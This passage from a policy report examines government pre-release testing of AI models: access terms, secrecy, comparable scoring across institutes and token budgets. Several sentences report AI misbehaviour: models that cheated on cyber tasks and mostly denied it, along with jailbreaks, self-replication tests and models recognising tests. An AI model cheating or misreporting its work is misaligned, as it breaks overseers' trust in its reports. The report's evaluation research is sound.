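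They also proposed that AI persuades people by giving them information, and expected this to hold for other models and issues because earlier research had found that information from humans persuades people. This led them to predict that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders, since it can produce information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 paper that cites the study, reports that result.

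The study used only paid British crowd-workers as participants, and its newest models date from spring 2025. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so the evidence that information is what persuades people is weaker than the evidence that the instruction works. Some of the study's findings also conflict with those of other experiments. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports a study in which conversations with AI did no better than a single basic argument, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Later researchers can work on this disagreement because both studies tested the same general claim.

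It was also slow. No official with a model due for release next week could have waited for it.

### What a national security agenda leaves out

Studies of how chatbots sway domestic voters would fit awkwardly into CAISI's national security remit, as would studies of discrimination, bad medical advice or emotional dependence on chatbots. Trump's classified benchmark is narrower still. It covers only cyber capability, so a model with alarming biology capabilities but no hacking ability would not become a "covered frontier model".

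There is still a strong case for this focus. An attack on a power grid or an engineered disease could do irreversible damage, so it makes sense to check before release whether a model could help cause one. Governments also know things about these threats that others don't. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, still praised the National Security Agency's cyber expertise as world-class and wanted the two agencies to work together. University researchers can study a released chatbot's political bias without anybody's permission, but they can't easily obtain an unreleased model with its safeguards off or find out which attacks a hostile state is planning. CAISI's small budget is another reason for it to concentrate on work that others can't easily do.

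That argument supports spending scarce pre-release time on security, but it is a weaker reason to stop a testing institute from studying anything else. The persuasion experiments used models that were already available, and universities shared the work.

### Cheap ways to learn more from a release test

A commissioner who needs an answer by a deadline can still ask testers to check one general hypothesis. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests a good one, that a model's score on ExploitBench, a quick benchmark, may predict how far it will get on the cyber range. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both, by 32% to 24% on ExploitBench and 17 steps to 11 on the range. If testers wrote down a prediction for each new model before running the range, they would know after a dozen models whether the benchmark can substitute for it. Testers who already plan to run both tests would only need to add the written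 prediction. UK AISI's tiered testing relies on this kind of link.

Officials who order a comparison can also ask testers what a person could do with the model if no rival model existed, and report the answer beside the ranking. They can have testers choose the tasks before seeing any scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. When testers add questions to a set, they can report results on the old questions separately, which would have let readers compare the censorship results across reports.

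When a government hires evaluators, as the EU's AI Office set out to do by tender in 2025, the contract can give the government the right to reuse the tasks and let other evaluators run them. This right is much easier to negotiate before the work starts than after a contractor has built a test it hopes to sell again.

The official's question has to come before the general one. If a model arrives late or the software breaks, testers should answer the official's question, drop the general hypothesis, and record that they dropped it.

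## Agreeing on access and secrecy

Testing before release is mostly voluntary, so testers and developers have to agree on what the testers will receive and what they may say about it afterwards. These terms limit what everyone else can learn from the tests.

### What an access agreement settles

Governments reveal little about their agreements with AI developers. NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements, for example, leaves out how long the testers keep the model, whether the developer reads their draft report, and who may publish the results.

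Independent evaluators have been more open about the terms they want. Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues (2025) wrote a standard, AEF-1, for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for independent tests of AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to put their own questions to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the test's scope and methods and over how they present the results.

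SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published the terms it works on. It asks for two versions of a model. One should be as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards. The other should have no safety filters or safety training, to show what someone could get from the model after defeating the safeguards. SecureBio reports which versions it had and for how long, and says publicly if this access was too limited for a sound judgement.

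The developer reads SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but it can't have a result removed just for being unflattering. If SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut affects the conclusions. SecureBio then publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's. That right matters because a company can omit outside results from its own report, as OpenAI did with the governments' results in its system card for o1.

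These rules guard against pressure from developers, but not from the government that commissions the evaluation. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government office could still rewrite a test report under an agreement that only bars the company from doing so.

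The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its usual access in an appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers work through an API, a connection that lets them send prompts to a model on the developer's computers. They sometimes get a model before its launch or with different safeguards. They often can't train a model further, which AISI gives as one reason it may underestimate what models can do.

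The European Commission may get much deeper access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, draft rules under the EU's AI Act would give it access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A regulator with those powers would not have to promise secrecy to get access to a model, but the power to inspect a model would not in itself allow it to publish what it found.

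Even governments that test a model together may not have equal access to it. Adan and colleagues examined the three joint exercises published by the International Network and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. It may therefore have been unable to repeat a test it helped design.

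### Five reasons for secrecy

The AI Security Institute reports that what evaluators should share "remains an open question" among those who attended an International Network discussion. The question is difficult partly because people defend secrecy for at least five reasons, and each justifies withholding different details. People can easily use a good reason for withholding one detail, such as a working jailbreak, as an excuse to withhold the whole test.

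A developer may not want rivals to learn that a new model exists, when it will launch or how it works. Protecting these trade secrets means withholding the model's identity, the timing of the test and technical settings that readers would need to interpret the score. Most of this secrecy could end when the model goes on sale, because customers then know its name and can test it themselves.

Companies could probably reveal more about their methods too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measured them against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. A company can hardly call a detail a trade secret when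 a close rival publishes the same kind of detail about its own model.

A public report could help criminals if it included a working jailbreak or the questions and answers from a test on weapons, so evaluators withhold the tasks and the details of what went wrong. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that they instead describe how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps offer invented examples. Evaluators can send the jailbreak itself to the developer, which can fix the weakness, and to other government institutes.

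A score is seldom dangerous by itself. News that a particular model is easy to jailbreak might attract attackers until the company repairs it, but a short delay deals with that. (Delay doesn't help with open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.)

Classified methods are harder to deal with. A realistic test of cyberattack or weapons skills may draw on what an intelligence agency knows, and publishing the protocol could give that knowledge away. If the protocol stays secret, outsiders cannot see the tasks or the scoring, and cannot check for mistakes. But American secrecy may extend further than methods of attack. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary framework, despite a September agreement with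 the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The framework presumably covers administrative matters, such as who submits which model and when, that would be of little use to an attacker.

Officials could keep the attacks secret and still publish how many models they have tested and how many crossed the threshold. They could also run an unclassified benchmark on the same models and publish how closely its scores agree with those from the classified test. Outsiders would then have some idea of what the classified test measures.

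Testers also hide questions to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't spot a badly worded question or a wrong answer key. ISED proposes publishing only part of each test. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. ISED also warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large part of the test. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks to compare models' scores on public and hidden questions. It also uses canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaks easier to find.

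Developers may see testers' questions when the testers send them to a model on the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's privacy is as important as the developer's but often overlooked. SecureBio keeps the answers to its questions private, forbids companies to train on the questions and gives them only overall scores, so that they can't work on improving at particular tasks.

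Item-level data, which record the result of each attempt at each task, are much more useful to later researchers than overall scores. A tester can withhold these data from developers and still share them with other researchers under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish any harmless questions once models score so high that the test is no longer useful.

Finally, governments may keep quiet to stay on good terms with companies. This reason for secrecy doesn't depend on any particular fact being harmful, so it could justify withholding anything, including the model's name, its failures and even the fact that it was tested. Scale, an AI company that became the American institute's first independent evaluator, offered developers even more secrecy. They could have Scale test a model and then choose whether to show the government the results. If developers mostly share good results, officials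 will think models are safer than they are, much as doctors overrate a drug when its maker publishes only the favourable trials.

The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), also leaves its members much discretion, describing outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". A developer that wants to keep its results private could still let the government disclose that a test took place, what it covered and that the developer refused to release the results.

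### How many tests have a public report

The gap between testing and publication looks large, as far as outsiders can measure it:

| Body | Tests it says it has run | Named in public |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 30 systems by December 2025 | 5 models by the end of 2025: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude |
| CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026 | At least 7 assessments by December 2026: o1, DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
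| International Network | No total found | 3 joint exercises |
| Classified US testing | No total found | None found |

The totals come from the institutes themselves. For AISI, the right-hand column shows the number of tested models named in the titles and summaries of its posts. For CAISI, it shows the number of assessments on NIST's public list plus joint reports with AISI, with each report counted once even if it covers several models. The two institutes tested o1 together, so it appears in both rows.

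On these figures, AISI had named fewer than one in six of the systems it had tested. CAISI had published seven assessments, fewer than one for every five evaluations, and at least three of the seven came out after it announced its evaluation total. Every CAISI assessment in the table since o1 has been of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. Access terms probably explain much of this pattern, because CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, and its instructions under the AI Action Plan explain some of the rest.

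The AI Security Institute's work in 2026 shows a partly similar pattern. It named the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a study of how far such models trail closed ones in cyber ability. But it also named several closed models that year, including GPT-6 Astra. The total of 30 systems predates this work, so outsiders can't tell whether the published share has risen.

The AISI figure also misses any model named only in the body of a post. The count cannot show whether the unpublished results were more alarming than the published ones, or why they stayed private. A developer or an official may have objected, or a busy tester may never have written up the work.

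### Partial release: the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the most ambitious attempt so far to publish findings from confidential tests. It draws on two years of work and combines results from AISI's internal evaluations. AISI does not label models or companies in the report, and it withholds information about its methods for high-risk tasks.

The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains why the institute decided to publish the report. Until then, the institute had mainly shared results within government and with AI companies, but it thought progress had become so fast that the public needed evidence too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published with the report on 18 December, adds that the government hoped to build trust and improve public debate.

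AISI says it withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Its only explanation for leaving out names is that the report is meant to illustrate broad trends and not to compare models or developers, but a chart with names would show the same trends. AISI most likely leaves them out to keep companies cooperative, though it does not say so.

Outsiders can check some of the work. AISI says it normally ran each task ten times per model and calculated its standard errors from the success rates on different tasks. A reader can see that this treats every task as independent. If ten hacking tasks all depend on the same trick, the error bars understate the true uncertainty.

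AISI tests self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, with a set of 20 tasks. It describes them all in a separate paper, so readers know that the report's trend uses 11 of them. Researchers can also repeat the results on SWE-bench, a public software benchmark. They can compare AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving with those of METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete.

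Readers can't check other parts without the models' names. AISI plots each model by its original release date, but in some cases it tested a later version. It acknowledges that this may make progress look slower than it was. A reader who had the names and version dates could move the affected points and redraw the line, but the report doesn't name the models.

The anonymity also makes it hard to tell why results differ. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or whether the models came from two companies, one of which had always been more careful. The second explanation is plausible because AISI reports large differences between companies' safeguards. A customer who wants the safer model also can't find out which one it is.

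The choice of which results to publish is also hard to judge. On one cyber range, AISI shows how models did on the first three of nine flags and leaves out the other six. Readers have to guess why. Perhaps no model got that far, or perhaps the later flags would reveal something dangerous.

An outsider can therefore examine AISI's statistics and compare its broad trends with public data, but can't reproduce most individual results or link them to other testers' findings on the same models.

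### Would governments lose access if they published more?

The best defence of confidentiality is that most of these tests would not happen without it. Developers can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and have an obvious reason to if they expect bad publicity. Confidential tests also do some good directly. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it works with developers to fix such weaknesses. On this view, demanding full publication would leave the public less protected, and AISI would have had no results to combine in its Trends Report.

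The cases in which testers published named results support this argument less than one might expect. After the American and British institutes published their findings on o1, OpenAI kept its agreement with the American one, and three more companies later signed agreements. SecureBio published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI and later tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) links to the non-profit's public reports on named OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Nearly a year later, Huo (2026) found in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

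Some of what testers publish is unflattering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

The best-documented threats to access and publication in 2026 came from the US government, not from companies responding to embarrassing results. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House had also told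 CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

But this evidence has a serious bias. The published cases come from companies that agreed to publication or at least tolerated it, so companies that would have refused are missing. SecureBio and METR also can't block a product, whereas a government's finding that a named model is dangerous could lead to a ban or drive away customers. The cases refute the claim that companies will withdraw as soon as anyone publishes a named result, but they don't show what a company would do if a government published something that badly damaged its business.

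Governments could learn more by asking for a standard clause in their next agreements. It would require testers to publish named results at a fixed interval after a model's release and to state which of the five reasons applied to anything they withheld. Developers would probably accept the clause more readily if it bound all of them, because a company whose failures are published while its rivals' are not has a good reason to withhold its next model from testers.

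## Designing tests whose results can be compared

Nobody can rank two models evaluated on different tests unless something links the tests. Without such a link, governments could publish every result with the model's name attached and still be unable to combine them. Testers can easily build in a link when they design a test, but they can seldom add one afterwards.

### What goes into a score

A score depends on the model, the tasks and the way the testers ran them:

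score = model ability − task difficulty + protocol effect

The protocol effect is how much the prompts, tools, limits and scoring rules raise or lower the score. Adding effects to a percentage can push it above 100%, which no model can score, so statisticians convert percentages to log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. On that scale, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about +1 and 88% about +2, while 27% and 12% become about −1 and −2.

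*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same equation. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a slope allows for benchmarks whose tasks vary a lot in difficulty. The equation has no term for the protocol, so differences in how testers ran a benchmark become unexplained error.

Suppose a British institute tests Model X on its own tasks and gets 73%, and an American institute tests Model Y on different tasks and gets 50%. X is better by one unit if the two tests are equally hard, but Y is better by one unit if the American test is two units harder. Both explanations fit the scores exactly. Running more attempts would make each score more precise but wouldn't help determine which model is better, because there are only two scores and six unknowns (two abilities, two difficulties and two protocol effects).

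Now suppose both institutes also test an older model, Z:

| Model | British test | American test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% (+1) | Not tested |
| Y | Not tested | 50% (0) |
| Z | 50% (0) | 12% (−2) |

Z is the same model in both places, so its two-unit drop must come from the difference between the tests. X beats Z by one unit and Y beats Z by two, so Y is one unit better than X and would probably have scored about 88% on the British test. Z is an anchor, something that two sets of tests share and that puts their scores on one scale.

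The anchor doesn't show whether the American tasks were harder or the American protocol was less generous, but that doesn't matter for comparing X and Y. To measure the effect of the protocol alone, both institutes would have to run the same model on the same tasks, each with its own protocol. A shared set of tasks can also be an anchor, but only if the institutes run it with the same protocol. Otherwise a difference between X and Y could still come from different prompts.

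All this assumes that a harder test is harder by the same amount for every model, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An institute that used a single Claude model as its anchor would misjudge how hard both benchmarks were for other developers' models. Using two or three anchors from different developers makes this error much less likely.

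Testers don't need to run every model on every test. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have added little overlap. Adding the same number to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they had to choose a zero point. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to zero. Their ability estimate of 2.65 for GPT-5 is therefore meaningful only in relation to other models and tests.

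### One model, three institutes, three scores

The International Network measured how testing protocols affect scores in its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks, so only protocol differences and chance could make their scores differ. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a trial of methods and acknowledged that the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

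| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the Singaporean team's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, so the model seemed to make nearly three times as many mistakes. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on the length of its reasoning. After the Singaporean team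 corrected its run, its score nearly matched the American one.

Few testers would mention either detail in a summary of their results. Singapore probably wouldn't have looked for a fault if it had been the only institute to run the test, because 89.9% is a believable score.

On the reading test, which had no such fault, the American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British one on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing content in an answer, after spending more time improving its prompts. Neither team was wrong, because basic instructions show roughly what a casual user would get, and optimised ones show what the model can do when somebody makes an effort. The Network found it useful to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which is much more informative than any one of the three scores.

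Gaps of this size matter because governments report smaller ones between models. On one software benchmark, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That comparison is reasonable because CAISI ran both models itself. A reader who took one score from CAISI and the other from somebody else could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

### The 2025 exercises

For its second exercise, in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the prompts for its cyber tests in advance. According to its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved the teams time in reconciling their results. The rest of the exercise tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked in ten languages.

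*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. A language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers checked its judgements. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning. If an institute relied on the automated judge, the judging method would therefore affect its results differently in each language, and the institute could mistake this effect for a difference in the model's safety.

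Translation can also change what a task measures. One prompt tested whether models would help someone infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user would be doing nothing wrong. A task like that can't be an anchor between countries, even with a good translation.

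Vij and colleagues named the two models but reported their scores only under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". Anyone can download and rerun both models, so they would be excellent reference points for later tests if readers knew which scores belonged to which model.

This made the results of the third exercise, in July 2025, hard to compare with February's. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested AI agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. The two agents behaved acceptably in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average, compared with 85% and 74% for the two chat models in February. Seah and colleagues warned that the models and topics had changed, but thought the drop might point to greater safety problems with agents. They may be right, but readers could have seen how much of the drop came from the new tasks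 if the Network had included one of February's models by name.

The cyber part of the exercise was better designed for learning about protocols. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, first with identical settings and then changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, which suggests that some details of a protocol can differ between tests and the results can still be compared.

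Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was an exception. Raising it made Model E less successful but hardly affected Model F, probably because other settings already limited how far Model F could stray from its likeliest words. The protocol effect in the equation is therefore not always one number that applies to every model. (In the summary of their cyber findings, Seah and colleagues swap the two letters, an easy mistake to make with models that have no names.)

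Faults in the test also affected the models unequally. The instructions for one task listed the file to open as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which made four out of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures but only 13% of Model E's.

### Who designs the test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues report that the institutes that led the joint exercises ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran theirs in the July one. The United States did not take part in July. Neither Canada nor Kenya has documented runs in any exercise, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries ran tests. The records don't show whether either country wanted a different role.

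Having one institute run every test has the technical advantage of keeping the protocol the same for every model and language. But that institute's mistakes would then affect all the scores, and nobody would have a second result to compare them with. The pilot exposed Singapore's fault only because three institutes had run the same test separately.

The members best placed to notice a mistake may lack the means to check for one. In the July exercise, the automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute has Kiswahili speakers but no documented means of rerunning the test with a different judge, and India isn't a member of the Network. A sensible compromise would be for the lead institute to run the whole test and at least one other member to rerun a sample with its own software.

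### The same tasks in Singapore and Korea

Singapore and South Korea went further and each ran a whole study. The July exercise had suggested that agents can mishandle sensitive information even when nobody is attacking them, so in 2026 the two institutes designed 12 realistic office tasks to study this. In one, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mention that the agent's employer is thinking about suing the other company, which the agent should tell only its own colleagues.

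In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report that the institutes in Singapore and Korea tested the same three agents on the same tasks, with the same scoring criteria and the same model as judge. Each institute built its own software to run the test. In Singapore's software, the agent talked directly to a simulated user, while in Korea's it had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last.

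These differences changed the results. On the six tasks Singapore designed, Model B completed 58.3% of its runs fully correctly and safely with Singapore's software but only 35.0% with Korea's. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the six Korean tasks, even the models' ranking changed. Model B met more of the correctness criteria than Model A with Singapore's software (93.5% versus 86.4%) but fewer with Korea's (84.5% versus 90.2%). This may be partly because Singapore left out 17 runs on these tasks that had reached its limit, which would tend to raise its scores.

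Some conclusions held with both sets of software. Model B had the largest share of fully safe runs on both sets of tasks, and none of the three agents was reliably both correct and safe. A company choosing an agent to handle private data could reasonably act on these findings. But a researcher who compared Singapore's 58.3% with next year's result from Korea could mistake the effect of different software for a decline in the agents' performance.

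### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network published a list of principles that its members accept. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should state their objective before they start, describe each evaluation separately, report the uncertainty of their results and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members thought that report templates would help but couldn't agree on how flexible to make them. Flexibility matters because testers using a loose template could leave out settings that a strict one would make everyone disclose, including the kind of detail that misled Singapore in 2024.

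The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave fuller guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. To make results comparable, its *Best Practice* says testers should always score answers in the same way. Whether they should also prompt every model in the same way depends on what they want to know. To find the most a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompts to each model, since a prompt that suits one may confuse another.

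This is sensible, but it means a score also reflects how hard the testers tried. Under the guidance, testers should record every change they make and, as AISI does, keep tuning tasks separate from scored ones. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On Cybench, one of the hacking benchmarks from the July 2025 exercise, only 8 to 12 of the 40 tasks would then count towards the final score. Two institutes that split the tasks differently might share hardly any scored tasks, so they would need to agree on the split beforehand.

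Testers could avoid much of this problem by running each model twice, once with a fixed standard protocol and once with the best prompts they can devise. The official would get the higher score, and later researchers could compare the standard scores across models. The difference between a model's two scores would also show how much elicitation affects its performance.

The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing tasks, mostly tests of capability. It doesn't cover building new tests, attacking safeguards, measuring what a model tends to do, or running uplift studies. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the issues specific to testing agents, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network will turn to agents next. So far, the members have agreed on how to run automated tests, which are the cheapest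 kind. Many of the results that worry officials come from the kinds of test the guidance leaves out.

The guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow every step, get the same score for the same model and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. Other open questions include which steps a tester with little money should keep, whether cut-down versions of expensive tests are good enough, and how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

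### When models outgrow a test

Even a well-designed series of tests ends when models reach saturation, scoring so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks saturate within months or years. Testers then switch to harder tasks and scores fall, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones because the tasks differ in difficulty.

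When a new test replaces an old one, running the same model on both makes their scores comparable. Suppose a model scores 73% on the old test and 12% on the new one. In log-odds, its score drops from +1 to −2, so the new test is three units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test would have scored about 95% on the old one, so a chart of progress can continue on the same scale.

Testers need to introduce the new tasks early, while some models still score in the middle of the range on both tests. One more right answer out of 100 makes a model look only 0.04 units better if it already had 50 right, but 0.7 units better if it had 98. If testers wait until every current model scores 98 or 99% on the old test, a single lucky answer could shift the whole new scale. Very low scores on the new test cause the same problem. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard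 the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them yet. The new set therefore also needs some easier tasks.

Comparing results over time also requires models that remain available. Companies withdraw old models from their online services, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. The way a tester hosts that copy can still lower its performance, so the institute should keep the software and settings along with the weights.

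Each link between tests adds some error. If each link has an uncertainty of 0.3 units and the errors are independent, a comparison across four links has an uncertainty of 0.6 units (0.3 times the square root of four). Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so this uncertainty is slightly larger than a year's improvement. Long comparisons are still possible, but testers should keep some of the old tasks for as long as they are informative and avoid replacing the whole set at once.

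### Face recognition as a precedent

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has tested face recognition software for more than 20 years in a programme that solves most of these problems. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers never see (NIST, 2018). This kind of test is called sequestered. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people as its main dataset.

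NIST tests every algorithm in a round the same way. When it reports how often an algorithm fails to find somebody who is in a database, it also gives the number of people in the database, the number of candidates examined and the threshold for declaring a match. The next round, NIST (2019), kept the same definitions while updating and extending the earlier results. NIST publishes the results with the developers' names.

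The repeated rounds show how quickly the technology improved. By NIST's account, the best software failed in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC. That figure applies at a particular false-match rate, so it shouldn't simply be added to the earlier series. The testing continues, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* counted more than 350 algorithms in one of the two main tracks in March 2026.

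Because the tests were comparable, NIST could also use them to answer a general question about bias. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined whether error rates differed by sex, age and race. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million images, according to SIA (2020), the security industry's trade association. NIST announced that most of the algorithms showed such differences. When the software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that the training data might be part of the cause.

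A test of a single product would have shown that one algorithm was biased, but not that the problem was widespread or that some developers had largely avoided it. SIA used the same study to argue that the most accurate systems had "undetectable" differences between groups. SIA represents the industry and has an interest in that conclusion, but it could make the argument only because NIST had reported results for each algorithm. A police force could use the same results to choose a better algorithm.

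The programme is voluntary, and companies take part partly because they can advertise good results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, announced its top results in the latest round in an August 2026 press release. AI companies also like to advertise high scores. NIST's July 2026 programme for testing AI models already uses hidden data and common scoring. But companies have less to gain from a public ranking of how well their models help people make weapons, and governments have good reasons not to publish the details.

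Face recognition is also much easier to test. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and customers buy the software to match them. The ability to attack real companies is much harder to define, and a cyber range only imitates a real target. Testers don't need special techniques to get a face recognition algorithm's best performance, so the protocol effect is small once NIST has fixed the settings. NIST also has millions of photographs, enough to measure an error rate of a fraction of a percent, whereas the cyber benchmark ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by more than two percentage points.

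NIST also runs the face recognition algorithms on its own computers, whereas testers of frontier AI usually have to send their secret questions to the developer. These testers can limit the damage from leaks by regularly replacing some questions, but each replacement makes the next round's results a little harder to compare with the last.

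## Running tests and keeping records that others can use

Two institutes can agree on tasks, prompts and scoring and still produce results that nobody can use a year later. The testers may have stopped the model too early, or a software fault may have spoiled some of the attempts, and afterwards people can find this out only from the records.

### How the token budget changes a score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent can use millions of tokens on a long task, so testers usually set a cap to save money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of raising that cap.

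The researchers, all from AISI, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. They added existing AISI results from two sets of cyber tasks, which brought the study to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the log of an attempt grew too long for the model to process, it summarised the older part and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it received each answer's score. On most benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

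The table compares these budgets with the ones that other testers usually allow. Where published budgets vary, it gives the highest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
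| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

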